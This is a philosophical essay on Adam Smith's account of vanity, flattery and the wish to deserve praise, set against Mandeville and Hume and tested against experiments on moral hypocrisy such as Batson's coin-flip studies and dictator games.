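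Calas and the manager might feel equally sure of themselves, so their confidence can't show which of them should listen to his accusers. A better test is what the accusers could know and whether they formed their opinions independently. The manager's staff have each seen him lose his temper. When a crowd repeats a rumour about a murder none of them saw, a thousand people provide no more evidence than the person who started it.

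Knowing this would have given Calas little comfort on the scaffold. Smith says that a philosophy confined to this life can offer people in his position "perhaps, but little consolation", and that only religion can comfort them effectively. They can appeal to God, the all-seeing judge of the world, who knows they are innocent and will in time declare it and reward their virtue. Smith extends the same hope to people whose merit nobody ever noticed, including those who were hardly sure of it themselves.

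The comfort depends on what God approves of. Smith attacks a sermon that the French bishop Massillon gave to army officers (III.2.34–35). Massillon told them that one day of their sufferings might have won them eternal happiness if they had offered it to God, but that their years of service had won them nothing. Smith finds that ranking the mortifications of a monastery above the hardships of war is contrary to all our moral sentiments. He compares the God of such preachers to a king at whose court "attendance and adulation" bring promotion faster than merit does. An acquittal from that God would be worth as little to Calas as the bribed court's verdict was to the litigant.

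Scholars disagree about how much of this Smith believed. AdamSmithWorks' *Smith on Philosophy and Religion* lists some who take his religious passages as sincere and others who think his whole moral theory depends on God's existence. Matson notes signs of caution. In the third edition, for example, Smith changed "religion authorises" to "religion, we suppose, authorises" in a phrase about divine justice. At III.2.33 Smith says that a virtuous man who doubts whether there is a life to come can't help wishing to believe in it. But if he came to believe in a favourable judge only because he needed one, that belief would not count as evidence in his favour.

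Without God, Calas could still imagine a judge with God's knowledge and benevolence. Matson allows for this metaphorical reading of the highest tribunal, and suggests that even the idea of communing with such a being can sustain us against the crowd. It might have helped Calas by reminding him that the people shouting at him were neither well informed nor impartial. But he would have had to supply the judge's verdict himself, from his own knowledge that he was innocent. The judge would therefore have added no evidence to that of the man within, who was shaken even though he already believed Calas innocent.

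If Smith's argument about unnoticed merit lets the bookkeeper take comfort in the approval that better-informed people would give her, it seems that Calas should be able to do the same without needing God. The likely answer is that she only lacks praise, while he is hated and blamed, and Smith thinks being blamed hurts much more than going unpraised. The approval that people would feel if they knew the truth may be enough to please her, but not nearly enough to outweigh what they actually feel about him.

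Calas would still have had his innocence and the chance that the truth would come out, as it did after his death. Smith is surely right that this is little comfort to a man about to die. But it may be enough for the bookkeeper if the office wrongly suspects her of theft, since she can go home to people who know her, and the money may still turn up.

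## What does Smith count as vanity, and where does flattery fit?

Smith has much less pity for people who let others praise them for things they haven't done than for Calas, who suffered because he was blamed for something he hadn't done. Smith calls such people vain. By vanity he means wanting or enjoying praise that one doesn't deserve, or more praise than one deserves. This is narrower than the ordinary sense, which can cover anyone who cares a lot about compliments. The bookkeeper would be vain if she hoped her manager would credit her at the Friday meeting with finding the double payment when her colleague had found it, but not if she had found it herself.

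Smith says most about who counts as vain in *Of Licentious Systems* (VII.ii.4), the chapter in which he answers Mandeville's claim that all regard for praise is vanity. Some vain people want praise for things that don't merit it, or merit less than they expect, such as their clothes or their carriage. Others, such as plagiarists, want praise for something admirable that they know isn't theirs. Smith also counts as vain the person who is content only while he can hear other people praising him, and who loves titles, compliments and being shown deference in public places.

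This last person doesn't quite fit the definition. A surgeon might deserve all the esteem she gets and still want to hear herself praised at every dinner. Smith may have noticed the difficulty, since he writes only that such a person "is said to be" guilty of vanity. We could reply that she wants more display than her merit calls for. Smith also suggests that she has come to prefer noisy expressions of esteem to the esteem itself, in which case she might be nearly as happy with applause meant for someone else.

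### Virtue, true glory and vanity

In the same chapter Smith ranks three desires. The best is the love of virtue, the desire to be estimable, which he elsewhere calls the love of praiseworthiness. The love of true glory, "the desire of acquiring honour and esteem by really deserving those sentiments", is second. Vanity, "the frivolous desire of praise at any rate", is far below both. The love of praise can therefore be good or bad, depending on whether the person wants only the praise she has earned.

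The bookkeeper's case shows how the three desires come apart. Each column describes someone who has only that desire.

| What happened | Love of virtue | Love of true glory | Vanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| She found the double payment, and the manager praises her | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| She found it, and nobody ever learns of it | Satisfied | Frustrated | Frustrated |
| A colleague found it, and the manager praises her by mistake | Frustrated | Frustrated | Satisfied |

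The lover of true glory and the vain man both want other people's esteem, but Smith thinks only the first has a just claim to it. She wants esteem for what is really estimable, and people would injure her by refusing it, because they owe it to her. Smith thinks she is therefore easy to satisfy and seldom suspects that people think too little of her, while the vain man is never satisfied. He takes the smallest neglect of ceremony as a mortal affront, because he has "some secret consciousness that he desires more than he deserves".

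The moral difference is clear enough, but the difference in temper is doubtful. Newton deserved credit for the calculus, and he was hard to satisfy about it. A person who knows she deserves credit may be angrier at not getting it than someone who suspects she doesn't deserve it. So touchiness alone doesn't show that a person is vain.

The love of virtue depends less on other people than the love of true glory does. Someone who wants both to earn esteem and to receive it can be hurt by rivals' envy and the public's ignorance. Someone who wants only to be estimable is safe from both, though even he enjoys thinking about what people's opinions of him ought to be. If they hate him by mistake, Smith says, they really hate the person they mistake him for. He compares this man to a friend who comes to a masquerade dressed as our enemy and would be more amused than hurt if we abused him. The comparison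 suits small misunderstandings better than it suits the case of Calas, who couldn't correct the mistake about him. Smith concedes that people seldom reach this degree of firmness.

Still, Smith says people always approve of both the love of virtue and the love of true glory. So wanting approval isn't a vice, though it is a lesser motive than wanting to deserve it and exposes us to disappointment.

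### The liar's view of himself

Smith claims that unearned praise gives little pleasure, so it is hard to see why anyone would lie to get it. At III.2.4 he considers a foolish liar, who entertains the company with adventures that never happened, and a coxcomb, a conceited man who pretends to a rank he knows he doesn't have. Smith explains that both enjoy themselves because each imagines himself in the place of the people he thinks he has deceived, and greatly admires himself from their point of view.

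We use much the same method when we judge ourselves properly. The bookkeeper also looks at her conduct through other people's eyes, but unlike the liar, she keeps the facts in mind as she does so. Suppose the liar tells a dinner party that he once pulled a child out of a frozen lake. The guests think he is a hero. When he imagines being one of them, he shares their admiration, and he can enjoy it as long as he doesn't think about having made the story up.

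This is an odd kind of self-deception, because the liar needn't come to believe his story. He would be alarmed if a guest turned out to have grown up in the same village. Unlike a lecturer who wrongly thinks himself one of the best teachers in his university, the liar knows the truth but avoids thinking about it. Smith attributes this to "superficial weakness and trivial folly", which keep such people from ever looking inwards. The liar may also be wrong about his audience. Smith says only that he and the coxcomb "fancy" that they meet with applause, and the guests may just be polite.

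The explanation also suggests why a liar wants an audience. When the bookkeeper pictures the office cheering her for her colleague's work, she knows she is imagining the cheers. The liar has real listeners, and it is probably easier to adopt a view of oneself when other people seem to hold it.

In Part VI Smith describes a more expensive form of vanity. A man dresses and entertains as though he had a higher rank and a larger fortune than he has, and enjoys seeing himself as he imagines he has persuaded others to see him. If he keeps this up for years, he may be poor long before he dies. Smith thinks this pretence is perhaps the most common of vanity's illusions, especially among obscure travellers abroad and visitors to the capital from remote provinces. He thinks it is always foolish, but less so for them than for most people, because if they leave soon enough nobody will find them out,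 and they can go home and save to make up for what they spent.

### Pride and vanity

Someone who really believed himself as grand as his carriage would have a different fault, which Smith calls pride. Smith compares the two at length in VI.iii. The proud man sincerely thinks himself superior, sometimes for reasons nobody else can guess, and asks others only to see him as he sees himself. The vain man seldom believes in the superiority he wants others to see in him. When we fail to admire them, the proud man is indignant because he thinks we have wronged him, while the vain man is more mortified than offended because he suspects we have seen him as he is.

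The proud man disdains to court anyone's esteem, and would rather lower our opinion of ourselves than raise our opinion of him. The vain man goes to great trouble to please. "He flatters in order to be flattered", Smith writes, and tries to bribe us into thinking well of him with politeness and sometimes with real favours. Smith lists "constant assentation" (agreeing with whatever someone says) among the vain man's methods. The proud man "never flatters" and is barely civil. But he spends his time with flatterers, inferiors and dependants, because he feels uneasy among his equals and superiors.

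Smith calls both pride and vanity forms of "excessive self-estimation", which is a strange description of a vain man who doesn't believe in his own superiority. It makes more sense if the vain man is like the liar, who may judge himself quite accurately but prefers the inflated opinion he imagines others have of him. The man who wants praise for his carriage is harder to classify. Part VII counts him as vain because a carriage isn't much of a merit, but he may sincerely think it is, and by the standard of Part VI that sincerity would make him proud. Smith allows that the proud man is often vain and the vain man often proud, and that it is sometimes hard to know how to class a particular person.

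Smith is surprisingly fond of the vain man. He describes pride as sullen and severe, but vanity as usually cheerful and often good-natured. The vain man tells only white lies, meant to raise himself, whereas the proud man rarely lies, but does so to lower somebody else. Smith thinks both are often well above the common level, though not by as much as the proud man believes or the vain man would like us to believe. This favourable view is hard to reconcile with *Of Licentious Systems*, where vanity is the passion of "the lowest and the least of mankind". Part of the difference may be that the vain man of VI.iii usually exaggerates some real merit, while the liar invents his. White lies of this kind can also do more harm than Smith admits, since a plagiarist who only wants to raise himself still takes the credit from the person who wrote the book.

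### What to do with a vain son

Smith also thinks that vain people can improve. The vain man at least knows what he lacks, while the proud man sees nothing in himself to correct and so usually stays as he is until he dies. Smith writes that vanity is often only an attempt "prematurely to usurp that glory before it is due", and that a son who is a coxcomb at twenty-four may be a wise and worthy man before he is forty. He concludes that "the great secret of education is to direct vanity to proper objects".

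Smith advises parents never to let their son pride himself on trivial accomplishments. But if he claims talents that matter, they shouldn't always discourage him. They should give him every means of acquiring those talents, and not be too offended if he sometimes behaves as though he already had them. Similarly, if a trainee boasts that she can prepare a firm's annual accounts when she has only read about it, the bookkeeper could give her last year's figures and an afternoon to try.

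Smith's reason is that the boy "would not pretend to them if he did not earnestly desire to possess them". This is too generous, since someone who pretends to speak Greek may want only the reputation of a scholar. The trainee's afternoon with the figures would help to show whether she wanted the skill or only the reputation, because someone who cared only for the reputation would probably find an excuse to stop. Smith's advice would also fail if her teachers praised her as though she could already do the work. He tells parents to tolerate the pretence and give the child the means to make it true, but flattery would only make her more comfortable pretending.

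### Flatterers and the people they flatter

We can take flattery to be praise or agreement given to please or win favour, whatever the merit of its object. It may be accurate, but as Eylon and Heyd (2008) point out in *Flattery*, the flatterer might just as well have paid a false compliment if that had suited him better. Even when his praise is accurate, it is no more evidence of merit than that of a reader who praises every poem.

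The flatterer's fault is that he praises people without regard to merit. He may deceive people this way without being vain. A courtier who praises the king's verses in the hope of a pension wants money, and may not otherwise care what the king thinks of him. Eylon and Heyd call such a person a manipulative flatterer, and contrast him with the obsequious flatterer, who craves attention from someone above him and only half understands his own motives. They compare the first to a snake and the second to a dog. Smith's vain man is a bit like both, because he wants regard for its own sake but seeks it quite deliberately.

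A person who enjoys flattery may have done nothing wrong. Suppose the manager wants the bookkeeper to work on Saturday, so he tells her that her report is the clearest he has ever read. She believes him and is pleased. If she had good reason to think well of the report, she is mistaken about the manager but isn't vain by Smith's definition. Eylon and Heyd argue that our weakness for flattery comes from something valuable, since honest compliments from competent people are worth having. A skilful flatterer may be impossible to detect, so she could protect herself completely only by distrusting everyone. She is more at fault if she believes him because she wants to and avoids rereading the report.

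It is worse to accept praise one knows to be undeserved. Smith says at III.2.8 that accepting it "can be the effect only of the most contemptible vanity", and at III.2.15 he treats letting people applaud us for what we didn't do as "a mean falsehood". By that standard, the bookkeeper lies if she just smiles when the manager credits her with her colleague's work. Smith's "only" is too strong, though. She might keep quiet because a client is in the room, and tell the manager the truth as soon as the client leaves.

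Knowing that praise is undeserved is also different from knowing that it is insincere. A singer may know that her agent tells all his clients they were marvellous. If she sang well, she can accept the praise without vanity, though it is no evidence of how well she sang. If she knows she sang badly and is still delighted by the praise, she is vain. Eylon and Heyd would also hold her partly responsible for the false praise. They compare flattery with bribery, and note that Israeli law punishes taking a bribe twice as heavily as offering one. They think the person flattered is especially to blame when he is more powerful than the flatterer.

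Smith's example of a powerful man among flatterers is Alexander the Great. Smith says that wise friends esteem such a man, but so much less than he esteems himself that he mistakes their moderation for envy. He drives them away and trusts people who pretend to idolise him. Alexander killed Clytus for preferring the exploits of Alexander's father, Philip, and had Callisthenes tortured to death for refusing to adore him in the Persian manner. On a groundless suspicion, he had the last surviving son of Philip's old general Parmenio tortured and executed, and then he murdered Parmenio too. In Smith's telling, the flatterers he left in power then divided his empire among themselves and killed every surviving member of his family. Alexander seems to have half believed that he was a god, so he didn't simply accept praise that he knew to be false. But he can hardly blame his flatterers for deceiving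 him, since he had killed people who told him otherwise.

His courtiers had good reason to flatter him after that, and we might not blame them much. The political theorist Daniel Kapust's book on flattery in the history of political thought includes a chapter on Mandeville and Smith, *The Bewitching Engine* (2018). Kapust argues that flattery isn't bad in itself, according to Tillyris's *Review of Flattery and the history of political thought* (2018). He separates cunning flatterers from dependent ones, who flatter because their position is precarious and who may be protecting themselves. Tillyris objects that most of Kapust's flatterers, including Smith's commercial agents, have at least some power, so they don't show how flattery could help people who have none.

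Smith makes a point close to Kapust's about dependence when he discusses civil war in VI.iii. When the law is weak and innocence can't keep anyone safe, he says, self-defence obliges most people to go along with whichever party is winning. He still thinks falsehood is base, but recognises that such people have little choice.

Kapust's interpretation of Smith is harder to accept in full. As Tillyris summarises it, flattery in Smith expresses our natural sociability, which includes our capacity for sympathy and our love of praiseworthiness. Smith thinks nature gave us an original desire to please, and the vain man's lively compliments fit that well. But someone who wants to deserve esteem has no reason to seek it through flattery, and good reason to stop when she notices herself flattering.

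### Does the brewer want to deserve his price?

In *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith contrasts fawning with trade. A dog that wants its dinner fawns on its master, and people sometimes do the same when they have no other way to get what they want. But nobody has time to win the goodwill of everyone whose help he needs. So when we want beer, we appeal to the brewer's self-love and talk to him about his advantage instead of our needs.

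Michele Bee proposes in *The Pleasure of Exchange* (2021) that this self-love could be the love of true glory, though readers usually take it to be a desire for gain. Bee counts three kinds of self-love in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, corresponding to the three desires that Smith ranks. Most scholars discuss only the love of praise and the love of praiseworthiness. In Bee's view, they overlook the most common of the three, the desire for deserved approval.

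The evidence for such a desire is good. Smith names it separately in *Of Licentious Systems*, and Bee adds VI.i.3, where Smith says the desire of "deserving and obtaining" credit and rank among our equals is perhaps the strongest we have.

It is less clear that this is a separate third desire. Bee describes it as a blend of the other two, which may simply be working together. The case in which nobody learns what the bookkeeper did would help to settle this. If she wanted only deserved approval, she would get nothing from her unnoticed work, but Smith says that people take real comfort in such work, which suggests that they also have a separate love of praiseworthiness. Bee also disagrees with Ryan Hanley, who reads the three desires as stages in a moral ascent. Bee sees vanity and the love of virtue as rare extremes, with most people in between. These views are compatible, since a desire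 can be both the most common and the second best. Smith clearly ranks the desires, and he also says that experience teaches us how common affectation and lying are.

Bee then applies the idea to exchange. Suppose someone spends two hours making an arrow, and a neighbour offers him something that took less than half an hour of equal effort. The neighbour suggests by this that he thinks the arrow was made badly or too slowly. If the neighbour instead offers two hours' work, he confirms the maker's own opinion of the arrow. On Bee's account, both parties want a fair exchange from the start because each wants the other to recognise what he deserves. Neither could get that recognition by cheating, just as the litigant couldn't learn that he was right by bribing his judges.

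This is an attractive picture of some exchanges, but Smith's books give it only indirect support. Bee acknowledges that *The Wealth of Nations* explains exchange by self-love without discussing what self-love is. Smith says there that we get our dinner from the brewer's regard to his own interest, which most naturally means his income. The contrast with dogs shows that we don't rely on the brewer's benevolence, but not which kind of self-love we rely on. Bee also cites III.2.24, but Smith concludes there that people want praise for its own sake, not only as proof that they deserve it.

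Prices are also a poor measure of esteem. If a rival brewery burns down, the brewer can charge more for the same beer, though nobody admires him more. Bee allows for this by setting aside monopolies and considering markets in which supply roughly matches demand. Even there, because the next inn is four miles away, a customer may pay the usual price for beer he thinks mediocre. The brewer may well want to deserve his price, but he would learn more about whether he does from the customer's opinion of the beer than from the price itself.

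## Could the wish to deserve praise be vanity in disguise?

When Smith ranks the motives for seeking esteem, he assumes that some regard for praise isn't vain. Bernard Mandeville (1670–1733), a Dutch doctor who settled in London, thought that all of it was. His 1714 book *The Fable of the Bees* includes an essay on the origin of moral virtue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville*, the essay traces our ideas of virtue to skilful politicians who made use of pride and shame. If Mandeville is right, a bookkeeper who tells her manager that a colleague found the double payment is as vain as one who takes the credit, though she wants a better kind of praise.

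### Flattery and pride

In Mandeville's account, lawgivers wanted people to put the public good before their own appetites. Nobody gives up a pleasure for nothing, and the lawgivers couldn't afford to pay everyone for every sacrifice. They noticed that nobody is too savage to be charmed by praise or so low as to bear contempt patiently, so they rewarded people with flattery, which cost them nothing.

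They told human beings that reason raised them far above the animals, and that such noble creatures should be ashamed to live for appetites they shared with brutes. Then they divided mankind into a lower class that chased every pleasure within reach and a higher class that mastered its passions and served the public. The proudest and most resolute people really did restrain themselves, for the pleasure of counting themselves in the higher class. The rest were ashamed to admit they belonged to the lower one, so they hid their failings and praised self-denial as loudly as anyone.

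Mandeville also explains why the scheme lasted. A selfish man gains when others deny themselves, and the people most in his way are those as selfish as he is, so it suits him to preach public spirit. In time everyone agreed that "vice" meant gratifying an appetite at society's expense and "virtue" meant acting against one's natural impulses for the good of others. Mandeville concludes that the moral virtues are "the Political Offspring which Flattery begot upon Pride".

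This is hard to believe as history, and Mandeville himself says only that this was "or at least might have been" how it happened. But flattery can work this way without a conspiracy of lawgivers, because parents use it too. In his example, a nurse lavishly praises a small girl's clumsy curtsy and says that she does it better than her sister Molly. Molly, who is four years older and curtsies very well, is ready to cry at the injustice until someone whispers that it is only to please the baby. Then she is proud to be in on the secret and joins in. The lies help the little girl learn to curtsy sooner, and being told the secret flatters Molly too, though she doesn't notice.

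Mandeville foresaw the objection that people who do good in secret can't be doing it for applause. He first rules out acts done from pity, such as saving a baby from falling into the fire, because he thinks the rescuer only spares himself the pain of seeing it fall. He admits that a few people do good in silence only from a love of goodness, but says their reward is the pleasure of contemplating their own worth. He thinks this pleasure is as sure a sign of pride as trembling is of fear.

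Smith is vulnerable to the charge of vanity because he describes much the same pleasure as Mandeville. At III.2.8 he says that self-approbation is "at least the principal object" about which a wise man can or ought to be anxious, and that the love of it is the love of virtue. Mandeville would have taken this as an admission that the wish to deserve praise is a form of vanity.

But Mandeville has changed the meaning of pride to reach this result. Douglass, a scholar of his work, points out that Mandeville elsewhere calls other people's opinion the true object of pride. According to the online forum Liberty Matters (2020), Mandeville later called the passion "self-liking", a tendency to overvalue ourselves and constantly need other people's approval as confirmation. The secret benefactor has made sure that nobody can confirm his opinion of himself. If he is content anyway, his motive is not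 the one Mandeville used to explain everyone else. Mandeville could reply that the man imagines an audience, but he could imagine one just as well without helping anybody.

### What Smith's reply achieves

Smith concedes a good deal to Mandeville. In *Of Licentious Systems* he declines to discuss whether generous actions come from self-love, because he thinks self-love can be a virtuous motive. He allows that even the love of virtue involves some reference to what other people's opinions ought to be. He also thinks Mandeville's system could not have fooled so many people if it had not "in some respects bordered upon the truth". He compares Mandeville to someone describing our own parish, who has to get a few things right to be believed, whereas a traveller describing a distant country can invent what he likes.

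Smith objects that Mandeville treats a passion as wholly vicious if it is vicious in any degree or direction. Mandeville counts everything beyond bare necessity as luxury, even a clean shirt. Smith thinks ordinary language makes this mistake easy to miss. We notice other people's passions mostly when they are strong enough to offend us, so words such as "lust" and "luxury" stand for the offensive degree. Mandeville can therefore describe a temperate man's enjoyment of his dinner with a word for excess and conclude that his temperance is a sham, even though temperance doesn't require him to stop enjoying his dinner.

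Mandeville also stretches the word "vanity". Most people use it for a foolish or excessive desire for praise, while he applies it to any interest in what others feel about us or ought to feel. Smith traces this way of using words to ascetic doctrines that virtue means extinguishing all our passions. By that standard, Mandeville could easily show that nobody was virtuous, and that trade and industry would collapse if everyone were virtuous.

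This answers Mandeville if he means that wanting to deserve praise is as contemptible as lying to get it, but it doesn't fully answer him if he means that both come from the same passion. Two things can differ in worth and still have the same makeup, as diamonds and pencil lead are both carbon. But a chemist can also explain why diamonds are hard and pencil lead is soft. Mandeville likewise has to explain why the same pride leads one bookkeeper to accept the credit for her colleague's work and another to refuse it.

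He would probably say that the second bookkeeper has learned to be proud of her honesty. That is believable, but praise for honesty she knows she lacks can't satisfy that pride. She therefore wants something different from what the first bookkeeper wants, and Smith's distinction becomes one between two kinds of pride. So Smith does more than give the motives kinder names, but he doesn't show that the better motive is common, or that people would have it if nobody had ever flattered them.

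### Hume on loving fame

In *Of the Dignity or Meanness of Human Nature*, Hume says that much of this quarrel is about words. If a philosopher insists that parents love their children only because the children are theirs, and that this is self-love, Hume will accept the description as long as the philosopher accepts the facts, including that most people with families spend more on them than on their own pleasures. Hume adds that if the philosopher is selfish in the same way, everyone will think well of him.

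Hume then finds two mistakes in the case for universal selfishness. The first is that philosophers noticed that virtue and friendship bring a secret pleasure, and concluded that we pursue them for its sake. Hume thinks this gets the order wrong. He enjoys helping his friend because he loves him, but does "not love him for the sake of that pleasure". Smith could say the same about the secret benefactor, who would get no pleasure from thinking about his goodness if he didn't care about being good. But this reply doesn't rule out that a man may begin to help people because he cares about them and continue mainly for the pleasure.

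The other mistake is to argue that because virtuous people care about applause, they want nothing else. Hume admits that when avarice or revenge plays a part in a seemingly good action, we naturally suspect that it is the whole motive. But he thinks vanity is so closely allied to virtue that we can hardly love good deeds without also loving fame for them. What people want to be famous for depends on their character. Hume says Nero was as vain about his chariot-driving as Trajan was about ruling Rome well. He concludes that loving the glory of virtuous deeds is "a sure proof of the love of virtue".

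Hume is right that what people want others to admire tells us something about them. If the bookkeeper could impress the office just as easily with her tennis, but would rather be known for honest accounts, she probably values honest accounts. But Hume's phrase "sure proof" is too strong. A politician who arranges to be photographed serving soup to the homeless wants the glory of a virtuous deed, but he may want it only because he thinks it will win votes. A man who takes credit for someone else's rescue also loves that sort of glory. Smith doesn't count this as love of true glory, because he requires a desire to earn esteem "by really deserving" it, and Hume's version needs the same condition.

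Hume also agrees with Mandeville about how flattery works. Hume says a man with a high notion of his rank in creation will try to live up to it and scorn to do anything base. Mandeville's lawgivers counted on this. Hume treats it as a reason for moralists to speak well of human nature, whereas Mandeville thinks it is funny.

### Thinking about oneself at the bedside

Even if the wish to deserve praise isn't vanity, it may still be too self-absorbed to be the best motive. May (2017), in *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue*, discusses a case that goes back to the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which a man visits a friend in hospital ultimately because he wants to do the right thing. It might be more virtuous just to care how his friend is. Smith's wise man seems worse than this visitor, because he wants to be a certain sort of person and might sit at the bedside thinking about how admirable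 it was to come, while the visitor is at least thinking about what to do.

A passage at III.3.4 strengthens this objection. Smith describes a man who would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. The man still wouldn't sacrifice all those lives to save his finger. Smith thinks benevolence is too feeble to explain this, and attributes it to a love of what is honourable and of the dignity and superiority of our own characters. It seems odd to be thinking about one's own superiority when so many lives are at stake, even if that motive would save them.

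Smith has a good answer, because he thinks that whether we deserve praise depends partly on our motives. If the bookkeeper visits a sick colleague in order to be an admirable visitor, and people praise her affection for him, she doesn't deserve that praise. In III.6 Smith says that a benefactor feels badly repaid by someone who returns his kindness only from a "cold sense of duty". So if she wants to deserve praise as a friend, she has to care about her colleague, and she won't manage that by thinking about herself. The wish may still help beforehand, by getting her to the hospital when she would rather go home.

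Smith doesn't think the wish to deserve praise is our only good motive, either. He opens his book by saying that we care about other people's fortunes even when we gain only the pleasure of seeing them do well. Sivertsen separates this claim, that we are not wholly selfish, from the claim that we are not wholly vain, and thinks Smith must defend both. Affection may be enough to make us act well when a friend is ill, but it is less reliable when strangers need help or when kindness tempts us to do wrong.

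May takes a similar view of the wish to do right. Suppose he at first believes it would be wrong to tell his mother a white lie, but then decides that kindness matters more than honesty in this case. A general wish to do what is right helps him act on his new conclusion. He thinks this motive is less often a problem with strangers than when a close friend needs us.

Smith still goes too far when he makes self-approbation the main thing we ought to be anxious about. A nurse on a night ward ought to be more anxious about her patients than about her opinion of herself, and an impartial spectator would surely agree.

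### A coin that nobody else sees

Mandeville and Smith had only anecdotes about what people do when they can look good without being good. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues created such situations in experiments. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie 2015) describes their method. A participant has to divide two tasks between herself and a stranger. One is easy and earns a raffle ticket for a chance to win $30, while the other is dull and earns nothing. She decides in private, and the experimenters tell her that the stranger will never know that anyone chose.

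Batson and his colleagues reported three small studies of 80 women students in *In a Very Different Voice* (1997). In the first, 16 of 20 gave themselves the better task, though only one said afterwards that this was moral. In the second, the experimenters suggested flipping a coin. Ten of 20 did, and nine of those ten took the better task. A fair coin would favour at least nine people out of ten only about 1% of the time, so some of the nine almost certainly ignored the result or flipped again.

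In the coin-flip studies that Sie describes, people who used the coin rated the morality of what they had done at 7.11 on a nine-point scale, against 3.56 for people who had not used it. Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered two ways people might appear moral to themselves while acting selfishly. They might misperceive what they had done or avoid comparing it with their standards. To test the first explanation, the researchers labelled the sides of the coin so that nobody could forget what each side meant, but the results stayed the same.

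Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy* (2002), secretly watched for cheating when people flipped a coin for the better task. The cheats rated their conduct at 5.56, compared with 3.89 for people who took the better task without flipping, so the higher ratings among those who flipped didn't come only from honest winners. In another study, Batson and his colleagues hung up a mirror, and people who flipped the coin no longer got the better task more often than chance would predict. Smith compared other people's view of us to a looking-glass, and an actual mirror seems to have had a similar effect here.

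Batson's groups were small, but *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* (Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange, 2019) reports three online versions with 1,151 people in all. Participants divided a five-minute and a twenty-minute arithmetic task, and could let chance decide. Of those who did, 68%, 88% and 69% ended up with the shorter task, so people cheated in every version.

We can also use these figures to estimate roughly how many people were honest. About half the people who flip a fair coin should lose. If everyone really used the coin, and no winner gave the short task away, then 63%, 24% and 61% of the losers accepted twenty minutes of arithmetic that they could have avoided with a lie. In *Moral masquerades*, Batson (2008) concluded that he and his colleagues had found little evidence of moral integrity and considerable evidence of moral hypocrisy, the desire to appear moral without making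 the sacrifices that being moral requires. But in two of the three larger studies, most of the losers seem to have made that sacrifice. Some of them may have suspected that the researchers could check, however, and Dong and colleagues had also made some participants feel morally superior beforehand, which didn't reduce cheating.

Sie doubts that taking the better task is wrong. If two people kneel to help a shopper pick up her groceries and see a bracelet at the same moment, each has an equal claim to it. But if one of them sees it before the other arrives, the first needn't offer to toss a coin for it. The participant who gets to divide the tasks may think she is lucky in the same way. This argument defends participants who never flipped the coin, but not those who flipped it, lost and took the better task anyway.

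### Paying to leave and hiding behind chance

Economists have studied the same question with the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides money with another who has to accept the division. Dictators often give some away, which might be evidence that they care about the receiver. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested this with 80 students at Carnegie Mellon University, 40 of whom were dictators with $10 each. After choosing a division, but before any receiver knew of the game, the dictators could take $9 and leave. The receiver would then get nothing and never learn of the game.

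A dictator who wanted only money should stay and keep $10, and one who also wanted the receiver to have money should stay, keep $9 and give away the remaining dollar. Yet 11 of the 40 left, including nine who had planned to give something. In a second study by Dana and colleagues, a substantial number of dictators again left the ordinary game, but only one left a version in which the receiver would never learn where the money came from.

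The dictators who left cared about what the receiver would think, and apparently not much about how she fared. They may have wanted to spare her a disappointment, which needn't be vanity. But a wish to deserve praise for generosity doesn't explain why they left, because leaving gave the receiver nothing. The 29 who stayed may not have had better motives, because they still had an audience.

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, tried to explain why 20 to 30 per cent of dictators typically give exactly half. They describe a dictator's payoff as

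U = F(1 − x, m) + t·G(x − ½)

Here x is the share she gives away, m is how fair her audience thinks she is, and t is how much she cares about fairness. F rises with the money she keeps and with m, while G is highest at an equal split. G is almost flat near that peak, so keeping a penny more than half barely lowers G, but she still gains the full penny. If she cared only about money and fairness, she would always keep slightly more than half. People who also want to look fair can have a reason to keep exactly half.

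Andreoni and Bernheim then let chance impose a low gift some of the time, without telling the receiver whether it had. Normally, a receiver who gets nothing knows that the dictator chose it. But if half of all dictators would choose to give nothing, and chance forces a gift of nothing three times in four, the probability that the dictator chose it falls to one in seven. As forced gifts became more likely, fewer dictators gave half and more gave exactly the amount that chance sometimes imposed. When the experimenters changed that amount, the dictators' gifts changed with it.

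These dictators knew what they had chosen, so they were hiding it from the audience and not from themselves. The effect may depend on how close the audience is. Andreoni and Bernheim cite an experiment by Koch and Normann (2008) in which what a more remote receiver could conclude about the dictator made little difference to how much the dictator gave.

### Whose evidence is self-image?

The table shows which choices we would expect from someone who had only one of three concerns, in addition to an ordinary liking for money and easy work.

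| What she does | Concern for an audience | Concern for self-image | Concern to be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a losing toss that nobody saw | Fits | Fits, if she avoids thinking about it | Doesn't fit |
| Accepts a losing toss that nobody saw | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| Pays $1 so that the receiver never hears of the game | Fits | Fits poorly | Doesn't fit |
| Gives less when chance may take the blame | Fits | Fits poorly | Doesn't fit |

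Smith's argument depends on the honest losers in the second row, but Mandeville can explain them too. He would say that they enjoy thinking of themselves as honest, while Smith would say that they see themselves as an impartial spectator would.

May thinks even the cheats give Smith's side some support. They could have taken the better task without flipping the coin, and nobody would have known. He argues that if they flipped it to look moral to themselves, they must have cared about being moral, since otherwise looking moral would not have made them feel good. He suspects that most of them had mixed motives.

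But May's argument shows only that the cheats accepted a moral standard. They may have wanted to feel that they had met it without wanting to meet it. Similarly, a man who leans on the towel rail while he weighs himself cares about his weight, in a sense. He thinks it better to be slim and would like to believe that he is, but he may not want it enough to exercise.

In one of Batson's studies, the mirror was on the wall but the experimenters had not mentioned that an equal chance was fairest. Participants' bias towards themselves partly returned, and four of the fourteen said that the most moral choice was to take the better task. If they adopted that standard to suit themselves, as Batson and his colleagues thought, they cared more about self-image than about being good. Lowering our standards makes it easier to approve of ourselves without making us more praiseworthy. The evidence is slight,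 and *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025) still lists whether moral hypocrisy goes with genuine or deceptive moral intentions as a question for future research.

None of these experiments tests Smith's claim about undeserved praise. An experimenter could test it by congratulating people on a score that a computer had recorded wrongly, and counting how many corrected it when nobody else could find out. Even then, those who did might only be protecting their opinion of themselves, because they would know the score was false.

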